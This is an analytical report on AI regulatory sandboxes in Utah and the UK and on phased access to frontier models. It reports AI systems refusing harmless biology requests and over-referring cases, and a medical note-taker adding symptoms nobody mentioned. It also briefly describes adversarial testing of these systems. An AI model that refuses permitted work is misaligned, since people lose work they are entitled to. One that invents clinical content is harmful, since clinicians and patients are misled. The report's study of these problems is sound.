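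Nolla's requirement of no missed hard stops has a similar weakness. If only five of the first 100 patients should have triggered a hard stop, a perfect record means that the AI caught all five. An AI that missed 45% of such patients would still have a 5% chance of doing that. More acne patients won't help much if few of them are pregnant or otherwise excluded. Invented cases would be a better test, and the state says independent auditors will stress-test the hard stops. Fadul says Nolla also ran more than 10,000 cases before launch, which could be good evidence if enough of them involved patients the AI should have turned away.

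The agreement rate is an even weaker test. If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of 100 patients, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. A quibble about the strength of a cream also counts the same as an objection to a dangerous prescription. And the rate can't reveal errors that the AI and the physician share. If a patient doesn't mention a stomach ulcer and the AI prescribes a blood thinner, a physician who reads only the AI's notes will approve it, and the case will count as agreement.

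Sampling adds a further problem. Suppose an update to the software causes the AI to give two patients a week the wrong treatment, and physicians check a random 10% of prescriptions. Each of these patients has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample. After five weeks there are ten of them, and the chance that the physicians have seen none is:

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

With a 5% sample, the lowest Doctronic's agreement allows, the chance is about 60%. A fault that affected half of all patients would show up in the first week. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch an AI that has broken down, but it can easily miss one that is occasionally dangerous.

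### From the patient to the state

The state relies on complaints and incident reports to find the rarer faults. Patients can complain directly to the office or to the company, which must pass the complaint on. In Nolla's pilot, physicians must immediately review any reported harm. The company must tell the state about severe harm within 24 hours, whereas the EU's AI Act allows up to 10 days to report a death. Reporting severe harm also pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician approval for every patient. Few of the other cases tighten supervision again by default when something goes wrong.

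Someone still has to connect the harm to the AI. A patient who starts bleeding two months after a renewal will go to a hospital, where the doctors may not know that an AI renewed the drug. Doctronic only has to report the harms it learns about. Nolla's weekly check-ins are better, and it is odd that the pilot with the milder drugs is the one that has them.

The published results from Doctronic are limited but mildly encouraging. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its physicians and the AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm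 to typical users unlikely.

*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, adds that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is the right comparison, since physicians don't always agree about a renewal. When the AI made mistakes, it was usually too cautious. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, later told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the AI often referred uncontroversial cases to doctors.

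These results came from the company, whose own physicians did the reviewing. The state responded by bringing in a third party to validate the data. It also changed the pilot in several other ways:

- It removed two drugs from the list, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, part of a headache medicine.
- It tightened the requirements on access to patients' health records.
- It had Doctronic clarify its liability in its terms and conditions.
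- It introduced the separate count of 250 for each group of medicines.

The feedback loop has therefore worked, at least between the company, the medical board and the state. The office also seems to have applied some of what it learned to later agreements. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of use.

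### The medical board's objections

Most of the pressure for changes came from physicians. In a letter on 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had approved the Doctronic pilot without consulting it and called for the pilot to be suspended. The signatories argued that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may stay on the wrong drug for months or years. The board's chair made the same point about blood thinners to The Philadelphia Inquirer, noting that patients' medical situations have often changed after six months. The American Medical Association has raised similar concerns.

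The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), refusing to suspend the pilot and pointing out that a physician was approving every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to later phases, when the AI acts before a physician reviews the renewal. The board's new AI working group now sees proposals before the state approves them, and the state has asked the board to help evaluate about 40 more.

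Doctronic disputes the board's picture of ordinary care, saying that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact or after a standard set of questions. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects and recent illness could be more careful than the system it replaces. But the comparison depends on what the physician already knows, since a family doctor who renews a prescription in ten seconds may remember the patient's ulcer. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May weighed the benefits of requiring access to a patient's existing records against the limited information that clinicians often have when they renew.

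The state also argues that the pilots improve access to care. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking a medicine. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and offers a free video visit when the AI can't approve one. Nolla's $4.99 subscription is also far below the $59 a month that Nolla Health advertised in 2025 for acne care with clinician oversight, although the two may not include the same services.

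Low prices don't prove that more people are getting care. After three months, the office had only anecdotes about benefits, such as help at night and in several languages, because it had left most measurements for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but the argument for accepting some risk from blood thinners is that some patients would otherwise go without them, and the state will need to count those patients to make that argument well.

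### What Utah can't settle

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law generally treats software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The office says its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority. The FDA could still decide that an AI system that prescribes without a physician's approval needs federal clearance. A company might then have to stop even if it had complied fully with its Utah agreement.

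It is also unclear whether an AI can legally be a prescriber. The law firm Quarles raises this question in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, and also asks what pharmacists must check and what happens when a patient transfers a prescription to another state. Utah avoids part of the problem by putting a licensed physician's name on every prescription, but in the later phases that physician may never have seen the patient's case.

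Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't decided who pays when the AI makes a mistake, mostly because nobody has asked them to rule on it (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Utah requires the companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to self-insure, so an injured patient should at least have someone to claim from.

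The state has begun to consider what could replace the temporary agreements. One option in its slides for the medical board resembles a doctor's career. The FDA would evaluate the AI's training, the state would supervise a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then police the AI like any other practitioner. This would need the FDA's cooperation, and the residency would have to include far more than 100 patients if it covered drugs like apixaban.

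## UK regulators test AI together with the organisations that use it

The companies in Utah's pilots treat patients with AI they built themselves, but many organisations buy or adapt AI for their own customers. Two UK schemes include these organisations in testing. In AI Live Testing, financial firms try AI on real customers or operations with help from their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the AI Airlock, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with developers of medical AI and with the National Health Service (NHS), which would use their products.

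### AI Live Testing

The FCA announced the scheme in April 2025 in its *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025). A survey had found that 75% of 118 financial firms used AI, but mostly for internal work. Many firms had working prototypes that never reached customers. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) lists the reasons they gave, including a lack of skills and doubt about how existing rules apply to AI. A few firms said senior managers held back because they feared personal blame if something went wrong.

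To join, a firm needs a finished prototype that it has already tested, and a plan for monitoring the product after launch and sharing the findings with the FCA. The use must matter to financial services, so a recruitment or marketing tool may not qualify. It should also help consumers, markets or competition, and have the potential to contribute to economic growth.

The FCA has run two cohorts of live AI testing. It named the seven firms in the first, and Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications* lists the eight in the second.

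| | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | July to September 2025 | January to March 2026 |
| Start | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| Firms | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, Scottish Widows, UBS |
| Uses | Many in retail financial services | Investment support, credit score insights, detecting money laundering, checking customers' identities |

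Advai, a London company that specialises in testing AI, provides the technical help. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026), each firm goes through discovery, framework validation and system testing. The FCA looks at the whole system, including human checks and controls on inputs and outputs, because it thinks a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it.

The FCA describes the uses by type, and its evaluation isn't due until early 2027, so it is hard to follow a real product through to its results, but an invented example can show how a test might go. If a bank wanted an assistant that explains to customers why their credit score has fallen, the bank, the FCA and Advai would use discovery to work out what could go wrong, such as the assistant encouraging a customer already in debt to borrow more. In framework validation, they would check that the bank's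 tests could detect such advice. A test of factual accuracy could miss it, since every fact in the advice might be true. The bank would then run the assistant with real customers and measure what happened.

AI Live Testing doesn't certify products, so the bank would decide for itself whether its system was good enough to launch. Respondents to the FCA's consultation asked whether 90% accuracy was sufficient or whether a firm should aim for 95%, and whether AI had to outperform staff or only match them. Over 10,000 answers, a system that is 90% accurate gives 500 more wrong answers than one that is 95% accurate. Whether that matters depends on how many of those 500 lead a customer to do something harmful, and on how often the bank's staff make the same mistakes.

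The scheme mostly explains existing rules to firms. The FCA has promised to rely on its current framework instead of writing AI-specific rules. It can give a firm individual guidance, and the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* also allow it to waive or modify a requirement "where appropriate". It is unclear whether any participant has received a waiver. In Utah, by contrast, companies join the sandbox to get a waiver.

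The FCA's focus on the firm leaves a gap when the firm buys its model from a supplier. Respondents complained that suppliers often can't or won't explain how a model reaches its answers, what biases it has or how often it is wrong. Some suppliers also update large models without their customers noticing. If the bank's assistant got worse after such an update, the bank and the FCA might detect the problem, but the company that could fix the model doesn't have to take part in the test. Some firms avoid these problems by using only models they built themselves, though this limits their choice of models.

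### The AI Airlock

The MHRA started the Airlock in spring 2024 to find out where rules written for conventional medical devices don't fit AI. In the pilot, it received 40 applications and admitted five products, four of which finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. In the second phase, it chose seven of 51 applicants. Most applicants were small companies, and about two-thirds of the products were working prototypes or hadn't yet reached clinical testing. Applicants had to describe a regulatory problem that their product raised. The MHRA interviewed a shortlist and picked a mix of products that raised related problems.

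MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes the seven products.

| Product | What it does | Main question | Tested on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from medical consultations | When does a note-taker start to influence clinical decisions? | Yes |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises patients' records when they leave hospital | How can the NHS monitor and update it safely? | Yes |
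| PANProfiler Colorectal | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | How should its maker measure accuracy if the comparison test is imperfect? | Yes |
| Octopath | Analyses tissue slides for cancer | What if the AI finds more than a pathologist? | No |
| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Coaches patients on a weight-loss programme, with a safety checker | When does wellbeing advice become medical? | No |
| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can its maker monitor it with so few patients? | No |
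| DeepX AI | Assesses suspicious skin lesions | How can its maker find and correct bias between skin tones? | No |

In February 2026, regulators, clinicians, patient representatives and technical experts met in workshops to discuss how the rules should apply to the seven products. Four of the products had no other test. The workshops could still raise difficult questions, such as what standard to judge an AI against. Octopath reportedly detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If the pathologists' count is the standard, cells that only the AI correctly detects are treated as errors.

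The other three products also went through about five months of testing on data. The MHRA calls some of this "real-world" testing, but it used retrospective or synthetic data and did not use the results in patients' care. The Airlock is therefore a much more cautious scheme than AI Live Testing. It also did not need to relax any rules, because its purpose was to examine how the current ones work.

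MHRA specialists helped design the tests, with advice from a committee that included the NHS, other regulators and the outside bodies that certify medical devices. PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank, helped run the workshops. The developers carried out the data tests and analysed the results themselves.

### A note-taker that adds things nobody said

TORTUS listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the clinician must review before adding it to the patient's record. When it joined the Airlock, it was a Class I medical device, the lowest-risk category, in which makers declare their own products compliant. Its stated purpose was documentation. But a language model can add a symptom or diagnosis that nobody mentioned, and a doctor who relies on the note might treat the patient differently. TORTUS calls this "drift" from the intended purpose.

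MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) contains the company's own account of how it measured drift:

1. The software splits each note into short chunks.
2. It checks each chunk against the transcript and any extra information the clinician typed in.
3. It passes unsupported chunks to another AI model, GPT-5.2, which judges whether they could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision.
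4. A note counts as drifting if at least one of its chunks could do so.

TORTUS used this measure to test two safeguards. The Shell checks the draft for unsupported statements and removes or revises them. The Context Guardrail screens what the clinician types, to block instructions such as a request for the most likely diagnosis. The company tested both safeguards on simulated and real consultations. It processed the real ones in the background, without changing what clinicians saw.

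| Safeguards switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail | 42% | 30% |
| The Shell | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulation but had no statistically significant effect on drift in real consultations. The testers added a prompt to every simulated consultation, and some of these prompts were meant to push the system beyond its purpose, which real clinicians rarely try to do. A company that ran only the simulation would have overestimated the effect of this safeguard in ordinary use, although it may still be worth having against deliberate misuse.

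A drift rate of 20% sounds alarming for a product whose chunks are almost all accurate. With both safeguards on, only about 1.3% of the chunks in an average real note carried a risk of drift. But a note has many chunks, and one is enough. If a note had 17 chunks and each drifted independently, the chance of at least one would be:

$$1-(1-0.013)^{17}\approx 0.20$$

The same calculation with the 2.9% rate measured without safeguards gives 39%, which also matches. The number 17 is only an illustration, but the calculation shows why a clinician can find nearly every sentence correct and still sign a flawed note fairly often.

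The measure gives dangerous errors the same weight as less serious ones. In one simulated note, the system recorded advice about when to seek help that the doctor had never given. In another, it stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, which could lead a doctor to overlook a lung disease caused by work. The measure also ignores omissions, so a note that left out a drug allergy could get a perfect score. The AI judge can also be wrong. TORTUS had planned to write the judge's questions with experts at the workshop, which would have given clinicians a rubric for labelling notes by hand. The workshop didn't get that far, and the company wrote the questions later.

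TORTUS already used both safeguards before the tests. The tests gave the company a way to measure drift and a platform for comparing versions of its product on real consultations without storing patients' data.

On 24 June 2026, TORTUS became the first product of its kind to be certified in Class IIa, a higher-risk category that requires an outside review. The certification can't simply be credited to the Airlock, because the work took two years, according to TORTUS's *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa* (2026), and so began well before the second phase. Clinical Services Journal's *Strategic partnership announced to expand deployment of AI* reported that the application was at an advanced stage while the product was still in Class I. The certified use now includes clinical coding, according to X-on's *TORTUS achieves UKCA Class IIa certification*, and clinicians must still review everything.

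The findings influenced the MHRA's recommendations. The agency concluded that makers should have to use a product's actual outputs and monitoring data to show, throughout the product's life, that it stays within its intended purpose. A statement of purpose and a disclaimer wouldn't be enough. So far this is a recommendation, and a competitor can still put a note-taker on the market by declaring it a Class I device.

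### Updates and fading supervision

In Utah, the state decides when physicians can stop checking every prescription. Participants in the Airlock's workshops raised the possibility that supervision could also loosen without anyone deciding it should. A doctor who has read a hundred accurate notes may only skim the next one. The MHRA therefore recommends monitoring human review like any other safeguard. Participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on a note and how much they edit it. These signals are imperfect because a doctor may also make few edits when the note is good.

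DeepX explored a planned version of the same change, in which clinicians would confirm fewer of the AI's assessments at each stage. The model might stay the same, but the product would become riskier because clinicians would catch fewer of its mistakes. A regulator that reviewed only software changes would miss this risk.

One way to handle such changes is a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker and the certifier agree in advance which updates the maker may release and what evidence each one needs. NHS England drafted a plan for Safe Summarisation that works roughly like this:

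1. The team proposes a change, such as a new prompt or a different underlying model.
2. The plan identifies which measures the change could affect, such as completeness or the rate of invented content.
3. The team tests the new version against thresholds set beforehand.
4. If it fails, the plan blocks the change. If it passes, a person still has to sign it off.
5. The team keeps monitoring the same measures after release.

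NHS England stated in advance the criterion the tool must meet before moving to the next phase. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly had no such criterion when they widened access to their models. NHS England could do this partly because it is both the tool's developer and part of the health service that will use it, so the people who set the thresholds can also get the evidence on whether the tool meets them.

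Good thresholds are harder to set for other products. Eye2Gene covers diseases so rare that a serious decline in performance might affect only a handful of patients before anyone noticed. Octopath detected about 91% of the cases it should have, but the figure varied from week to week as the mix of patients changed. A strict threshold would therefore stop the product over harmless fluctuations, but loosening it could let a real fault go undetected.

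UK law had no formal provision for these plans during the tests. Draft regulations published in 2026 include one for devices that need an outside certifier. The Airlock probably helped the MHRA understand what such plans should contain, but the idea was already established internationally, and the MHRA had already published principles for it.

### What other firms can learn

The MHRA's case study report runs to 160 pages, names all seven products and includes results that were inconvenient for their makers, whereas a firm leaving an EU sandbox can keep its exit report private. But the MHRA warns on its *AI Airlock* page that the reports are not formal guidance, so a company that follows them can't be sure of satisfying an inspector.

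Woodnewton, a research agency that the MHRA hired to evaluate the programme's second phase, found that participants were very satisfied with how the MHRA ran it. Their most consistent concern was that the discussions hadn't yet led to clearer guidance or policy. Some also found the workshops too theoretical or thought that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. The programme's technical experts wanted six to 12 months for testing.

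The MHRA accepts most of this. Its *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) had already described the results as a "snapshot" of longer validation work, and the agency had also passed its findings to a national commission that advises it on new rules. The second phase ended with 31 recommendations, many of which were for the MHRA itself to write guidance. A third phase, which focuses on monitoring products after sale, opened on 6 October 2026 with three years of funding. Academics and other developers can now apply, as well as device makers.

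The FCA has been quicker to publish advice but has revealed less about the tests behind it. In October, it published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice that draws partly on AI Live Testing. According to a summary in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the paper is meant to help firms apply the existing framework. It therefore clarified the rules without changing them, and at least one adviser to the industry read it that way (Actuarial Post, *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*). In November, the FCA (2026) added a public resource with real examples of how financial firms use AI. Respondents had asked for this kind of material in 2025, and one pointed out that firms find their peers' examples more convincing than theoretical advice.

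It is harder to tell whether AI Live Testing changed any participant's product or controls. The FCA originally planned to test for about 12 months and then publish an evaluation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA applications for AI Live Testing are now open* (2025). The second cohort is now due to finish at the end of 2026, according to The Paypers' *FCA selects second cohort for AI Live Testing programme* (2026), with the evaluation to follow in the first quarter of 2027. Until it is published, firms outside the scheme can read the FCA's advice but can see little of the evidence behind it.

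### Small cohorts and close relationships

AI Live Testing has had 15 places, two of which went to Scottish Widows. Eleven products have completed the Airlock. All the participants volunteered, and the FCA required its participants to have tested their products already, so the firms most likely to harm customers were probably the least likely to take part. The FCA says its criteria are meant to produce a diverse sample that represents the sector, but it can only choose from firms that apply.

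How much this matters depends on what a regulator wants to learn. A single product can reveal that a rule is ambiguous, as TORTUS did. But 14 well-prepared financial firms can't show how often AI harms customers across the industry. To measure that, the FCA needs its ordinary supervision and complaints from the public. The FCA also reviewed the use of AI in retail finance after MPs criticised the regulators, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026).

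A regulator that helps firms launch products may also become reluctant to find fault with them. Some of the FCA's dealings with companies could support this concern. Advai, NatWest and Palindrome responded to the consultation on AI Live Testing before joining the scheme, Advai as the technical partner. Another AI company, Faculty, takes some credit for the scheme's design in *FCA to pilot AI Live Testing initiative for UK financial firms*. Anthropic supports the Supercharged Sandbox, a related scheme for earlier-stage products, and the FCA presented this as part of its commitment to economic growth. None of this is improper, and a regulator can hardly design a technical scheme without talking to technical companies. But if a tested product later harmed customers, the FCA would have to investigate something it had helped to launch.

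Respondents wanted the FCA to keep AI Live Testing separate from supervision, and a few asked for a "safe harbour" for firms that disclose failures. Firms will be more open if the people they talk to can't punish them, but a supervisor might then not hear about a serious problem. The October paper combines examples from supervision and testing, which suggests a reasonable compromise for general lessons, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a test reveals that one firm is harming its customers.

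The FCA's main answer is that it has to work with firms to find out what responsible AI means in practice. It also points out that it chooses participants competitively, doesn't certify their products and will publish what it learns. The evaluation will be a good test of this, especially if it includes products that failed.

The MHRA has more safeguards against becoming too close to developers, including a broad expert committee and an independent evaluator. But Woodnewton relied heavily on the views of people involved in the programme, who would probably also report high satisfaction if the regulator had been too accommodating.

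TORTUS shows how a participant can benefit. Its website advertises that it "co-developed the regulatory pathway" for its type of product with the MHRA, but the MHRA's case study report states that the studies are the companies' own work and not MHRA policy. TORTUS also concluded that all such products should consider a system for reducing invented content. It already has one, the Shell, and some competitors may not. Its data support the advice, and the MHRA has so far recommended broader guidance on monitoring and human review without requiring anyone to build a version of the Shell.

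## What phased access does to companies that want the new capabilities

A company outside a preview still has to plan around it. It may have to wait for a model or lose access to one without warning. It may also receive a weaker version, have legitimate work blocked, or have to pay to prove it is trustworthy. All five happened in 2026, but evidence of how much they harmed companies is limited.

| Effect | Example from 2026 | Evidence of the cost |
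|---|---|---|
| Waiting | British and euro-area banks without Mythos | Dates and supervisors' statements, but no estimate of losses |
| Sudden loss | Fable 5 in June | Analysts' opinions |
| Weaker version | GPT-6 Astra without Daybreak access | OpenAI's own tests |
| Blocked work | Harmless biology requests that Astra refused | One outside test and individual complaints |
| Verification | Background checks and security keys | Published requirements, but no prices |

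Developers could fill some of these gaps, but Wan and colleagues found that they disclose especially little about how customers use their models and what effects that use has.

### Why banks outside the United States waited

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank that Anthropic named as a launch partner for Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. Other large US banks soon got Mythos too. By mid-May they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged (Insurance Journal, 2026). Those findings are the best available indication of what banks without access were missing, although they don't show how serious the weaknesses were.

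Anthropic planned to add European banks "soon", according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026), published on 21 April. Nearly three months later, big British banks still had no date. The reason for the delay changed along the way:

| Period (2026) | Access outside the United States | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| April | No European bank on the launch list | Anthropic's choice of partners |
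| Late April and May | The White House blocked a proposal to add about 70 organisations | Political opposition |
| Early June | Anthropic added about 150 organisations, some of them abroad | Expansion after work with the US government |
| 12–30 June | Foreign users lost Mythos 5 | US export controls |
| July | Anthropic began restoring access abroad | Continuing coordination with the US government |

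In the spring, the White House objected that the model could be misused and that the secure facilities and monitoring needed for a larger group didn't exist yet. Meanwhile, the US National Security Agency was already using the model. The objections may have been sincere, but an ally would understandably ask why the same caution didn't apply at home.

Access became a diplomatic matter. On 12 May, Japan's three largest banks discussed access to Mythos with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the American side promised to consider their request favourably (Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model*). A day later, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) quoted a source who expected the banks to have access by the end of the month. But after the June order, White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance"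 of an exemption for Britain, Koopman (2026) reports in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

EU law probably doesn't explain why only one of the two vendors kept European customers waiting, since the same law applied to both. OpenAI gave European companies access to its latest models in May and offered the European Commission access to its cybersecurity features, according to teiss.

Europeans also sometimes get a product late for commercial reasons, such as when Google releases a model one country at a time. A vendor that blames a delay today on the AI Act's high-risk rules has a weak case, because the main duties don't begin until December 2027. It would have to cite another law, such as data protection law.

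### What the banks and their supervisors did

Many of the excluded banks turned to OpenAI. It offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to nine leading UK banks, and several Japanese financial institutions got GPT-5.5 for cyber defence, according to Retail Banker International. A source told Axios that GPT-5.5-Cyber was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, though Mythos did slightly better on one major test (Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026)). A British bank that accepted the offer therefore lost less by going without Mythos than one would think from the arguments over it. But it still depended on an American company that the US government could restrict.

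Supervisors disagreed about how much access would help. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted "all relevant institutions" to have the technology to avoid distorting competition, as Bloomberg Law's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) reported. Switzerland's regulator, FINMA, warned that immediate, broad access could endanger Swiss banks because their security teams might not cope with the number of findings. Project Glasswing's experience with open-source maintainers suggests that FINMA's concern was reasonable, although a large bank has far more staff than a volunteer project.

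Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026) that lack of access to Mythos was "not an excuse for inaction". He said banks should search for flaws with the AI tools they already had, fix minor ones immediately, and watch what banks with Mythos were prioritising. Minor flaws had become more important, he added, because Mythos could quickly combine several of them into a serious attack.

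In July, the ECB gave banks until 31 October to submit plans for defending themselves against AI-enabled attacks. It postponed a separate IT survey to give them time. In *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, Canepa contrasts this with the Bank of England, whose governor, Andrew Bailey, preferred to discuss vulnerabilities with banks and said it was "not about issuing edicts".

Neither approach could get a bank access to Mythos. According to ActuIA's *AI & Banks*, EU law requires some banks to undergo simulated attacks but doesn't require supervisors to guarantee them the tools. The ECB's demands were still reasonable, since a bank without the model can list its exposed systems and speed up its patching.

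The British finance ministry's two "AI champions" proposed longer-term alternatives. Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer, said in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that only a very small number of banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the UK arms of US lenders. She wanted Britain to build its own models and develop relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds suggested that Britain designate AI companies as "critical" suppliers to the finance sector, which would bring them under the financial regulators. The regulators could then examine how well a vendor prepares for disruption, but they couldn't override an order from Washington.

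### Whether early access protects everyone else

Firms without early access still get some of its benefits. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, every bank whose staff use the browser could install the safer version. The same applies to other widely used software, so it made sense for Anthropic to start with the companies that maintain it. But this doesn't help a bank with programs it wrote itself, and old in-house systems were a large part of what worried the banks.

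A public fix can increase the danger for a slow firm. Elderson warned that Mythos can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, and produce in hours an attack that used to take weeks. If an attacker with a similar model needs six hours, a firm that updates its browsers the same afternoon may be safe, but one that updates monthly could be vulnerable for weeks to a flaw that few people had known about.

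Early access therefore protects outsiders if they use the same software and install fixes quickly. A small company that lets its software update automatically may benefit more than a large bank that tests every patch first. Hospitals and other organisations with specialised equipment that they can't easily update would benefit least.

### The advantage of knowing the rules

Size also matters among the companies that build AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that officials presented the White House's testing framework to only a handful of companies in August. Semafor adds that the administration generally kept smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions.

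In September, 28 organisations, including the free-market group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that some parts may need to stay confidential, but argue that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could let those companies influence their own regulation and entrench the use of their models.

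Phased access could favor large developers of closed models. A developer that knows how the review works can judge whether its next model will need one and promise customers a realistic launch date, while a smaller rival has to guess. Large developers also help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model early, and would naturally suggest their best customers. Businesses may also come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

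The framework may help some smaller developers, though. Nolan's sources said it appears to leave out open-weight models, so companies that make them would face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up. But even companies that work with these models didn't know whether they could submit one voluntarily. If they can't, a bank's purchasing team might reject their model for lacking an approval they had no way to get.

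The letter gives no example of a customer choosing a large vendor because of the framework, so the effect on the market is still a prediction, though a plausible one. Publishing the procedure while keeping the tests secret would remove much of large vendors' advantage with little loss of security.

### Preparing to lose a model overnight

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, three days after it went on sale. In *Total Recall*, its advice to businesses, the research firm Forrester considers substantial damage unlikely because most enterprises hadn't yet built the model into their products. This is an informed opinion rather than a count of losses, but it makes sense, since a suspension after a year would be much worse. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya stresses that foreign users had only a few hours' notice and no transition period.

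Suppose an insurer uses a frontier model to summarise claims. Advice from Forrester and Greenberg Traurig suggests that it should:

1. List every task that depends on the model, including those inside software it buys from suppliers. Some products switch to a vendor's newest model automatically, so the insurer may be using a model it never chose.
2. Send all requests through an intermediate layer, so that staff can change the model in one place.
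3. Test a substitute on real claims beforehand, because another model may respond differently to the same instructions.
4. Check that promises to customers, data rules and industry regulations allow the substitute.
5. If the model disappears, switch over and record when this happened and which model took its place.

The choice of substitute depends on which restriction the insurer is preparing for. In June, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 stayed available, so switching to it would have been enough. If the government restricted every Anthropic model, the insurer would need a model from another vendor. A second American vendor would work unless the restriction covered all American models above a certain capability.

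Forrester says fleeing to a non-US provider is the wrong response because it exchanges one government's control for another's. It still recommends considering foreign vendors as a backup and running some models locally. This is sensible for a critical service, but testing and maintaining three or four models for a minor office tool would probably cost more than an occasional outage.

### What the contract says

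Most standard contracts leave the customer with the risk of a suspension. Michels, Millard and abou Farhat (2026), in *Chat Ts&Cs*, analysed 20 such contracts from American, European and Chinese providers. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), a law firm's response to the June order, summarises their findings on suspensions and suggests better terms.

| Issue | Common standard term | What a customer could ask for |
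|---|---|---|
| Government orders | They excuse the vendor from providing the service | Proper notice, efforts to overcome the disruption, and a quick return to service |
| Payment during a suspension | The customer usually still has to pay | A lower fee if only a weaker model is available, or the right to leave without penalty |
| Export controls | The customer promises to obey them | The vendor identifies restricted products and obtains the permits |

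A promise of advance notice would have been little help in June, because Anthropic had to act at once. Forrester notes that the law may even forbid a vendor from warning its customers. The lower fee and the right to leave are more useful, since they apply even when neither side could have predicted the order.

In Bristows' experience, vendors will negotiate these terms if the deal is large or strategic enough. A small firm will usually have to accept the standard contract and rely on its fallback model.

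Even companies that could negotiate had often not thought about AI-specific terms. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that such terms were rare. The search covered only publicly filed contracts, and the article came out two weeks before the June order, so newer contracts may include these terms more often.

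### Weaker versions, blocked work and the price of verification

A company may not realise it has the weaker version of a model. Standard Astra, for example, wrote almost none of the exploits it could write with Daybreak Blue access. A security team that had tried only the standard version could wrongly conclude that Astra wasn't good at writing exploits. For most office work, the difference probably matters much less.

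Wrongly blocked requests are easier to notice, and even a low refusal rate can waste hours of work. If a biotech firm's 40 researchers each sent 25 harmless requests a day, SecureBio's refusal rates would mean about 47 refusals with Astra and ten with GPT-5.6 Sol. If each refusal wasted five minutes, a figure invented for this example, the firm would lose nearly four hours of work a day with Astra and 50 minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real figures for lost time would have to come from customers, who so far have mostly made only complaints public.

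Verified access can restore some of the blocked capabilities, but it requires staff time, background checks and secure devices. Many of these costs are the same for a small team as for a large one. If a firm spent $30,000 on getting approved, that would be $10,000 per user with three users but $400 with 75. The $30,000 is another invented figure, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish what applicants must do but not what it typically costs them. Some small firms, such as a penetration-testing company less than a year old, can't get approved however much they spend.

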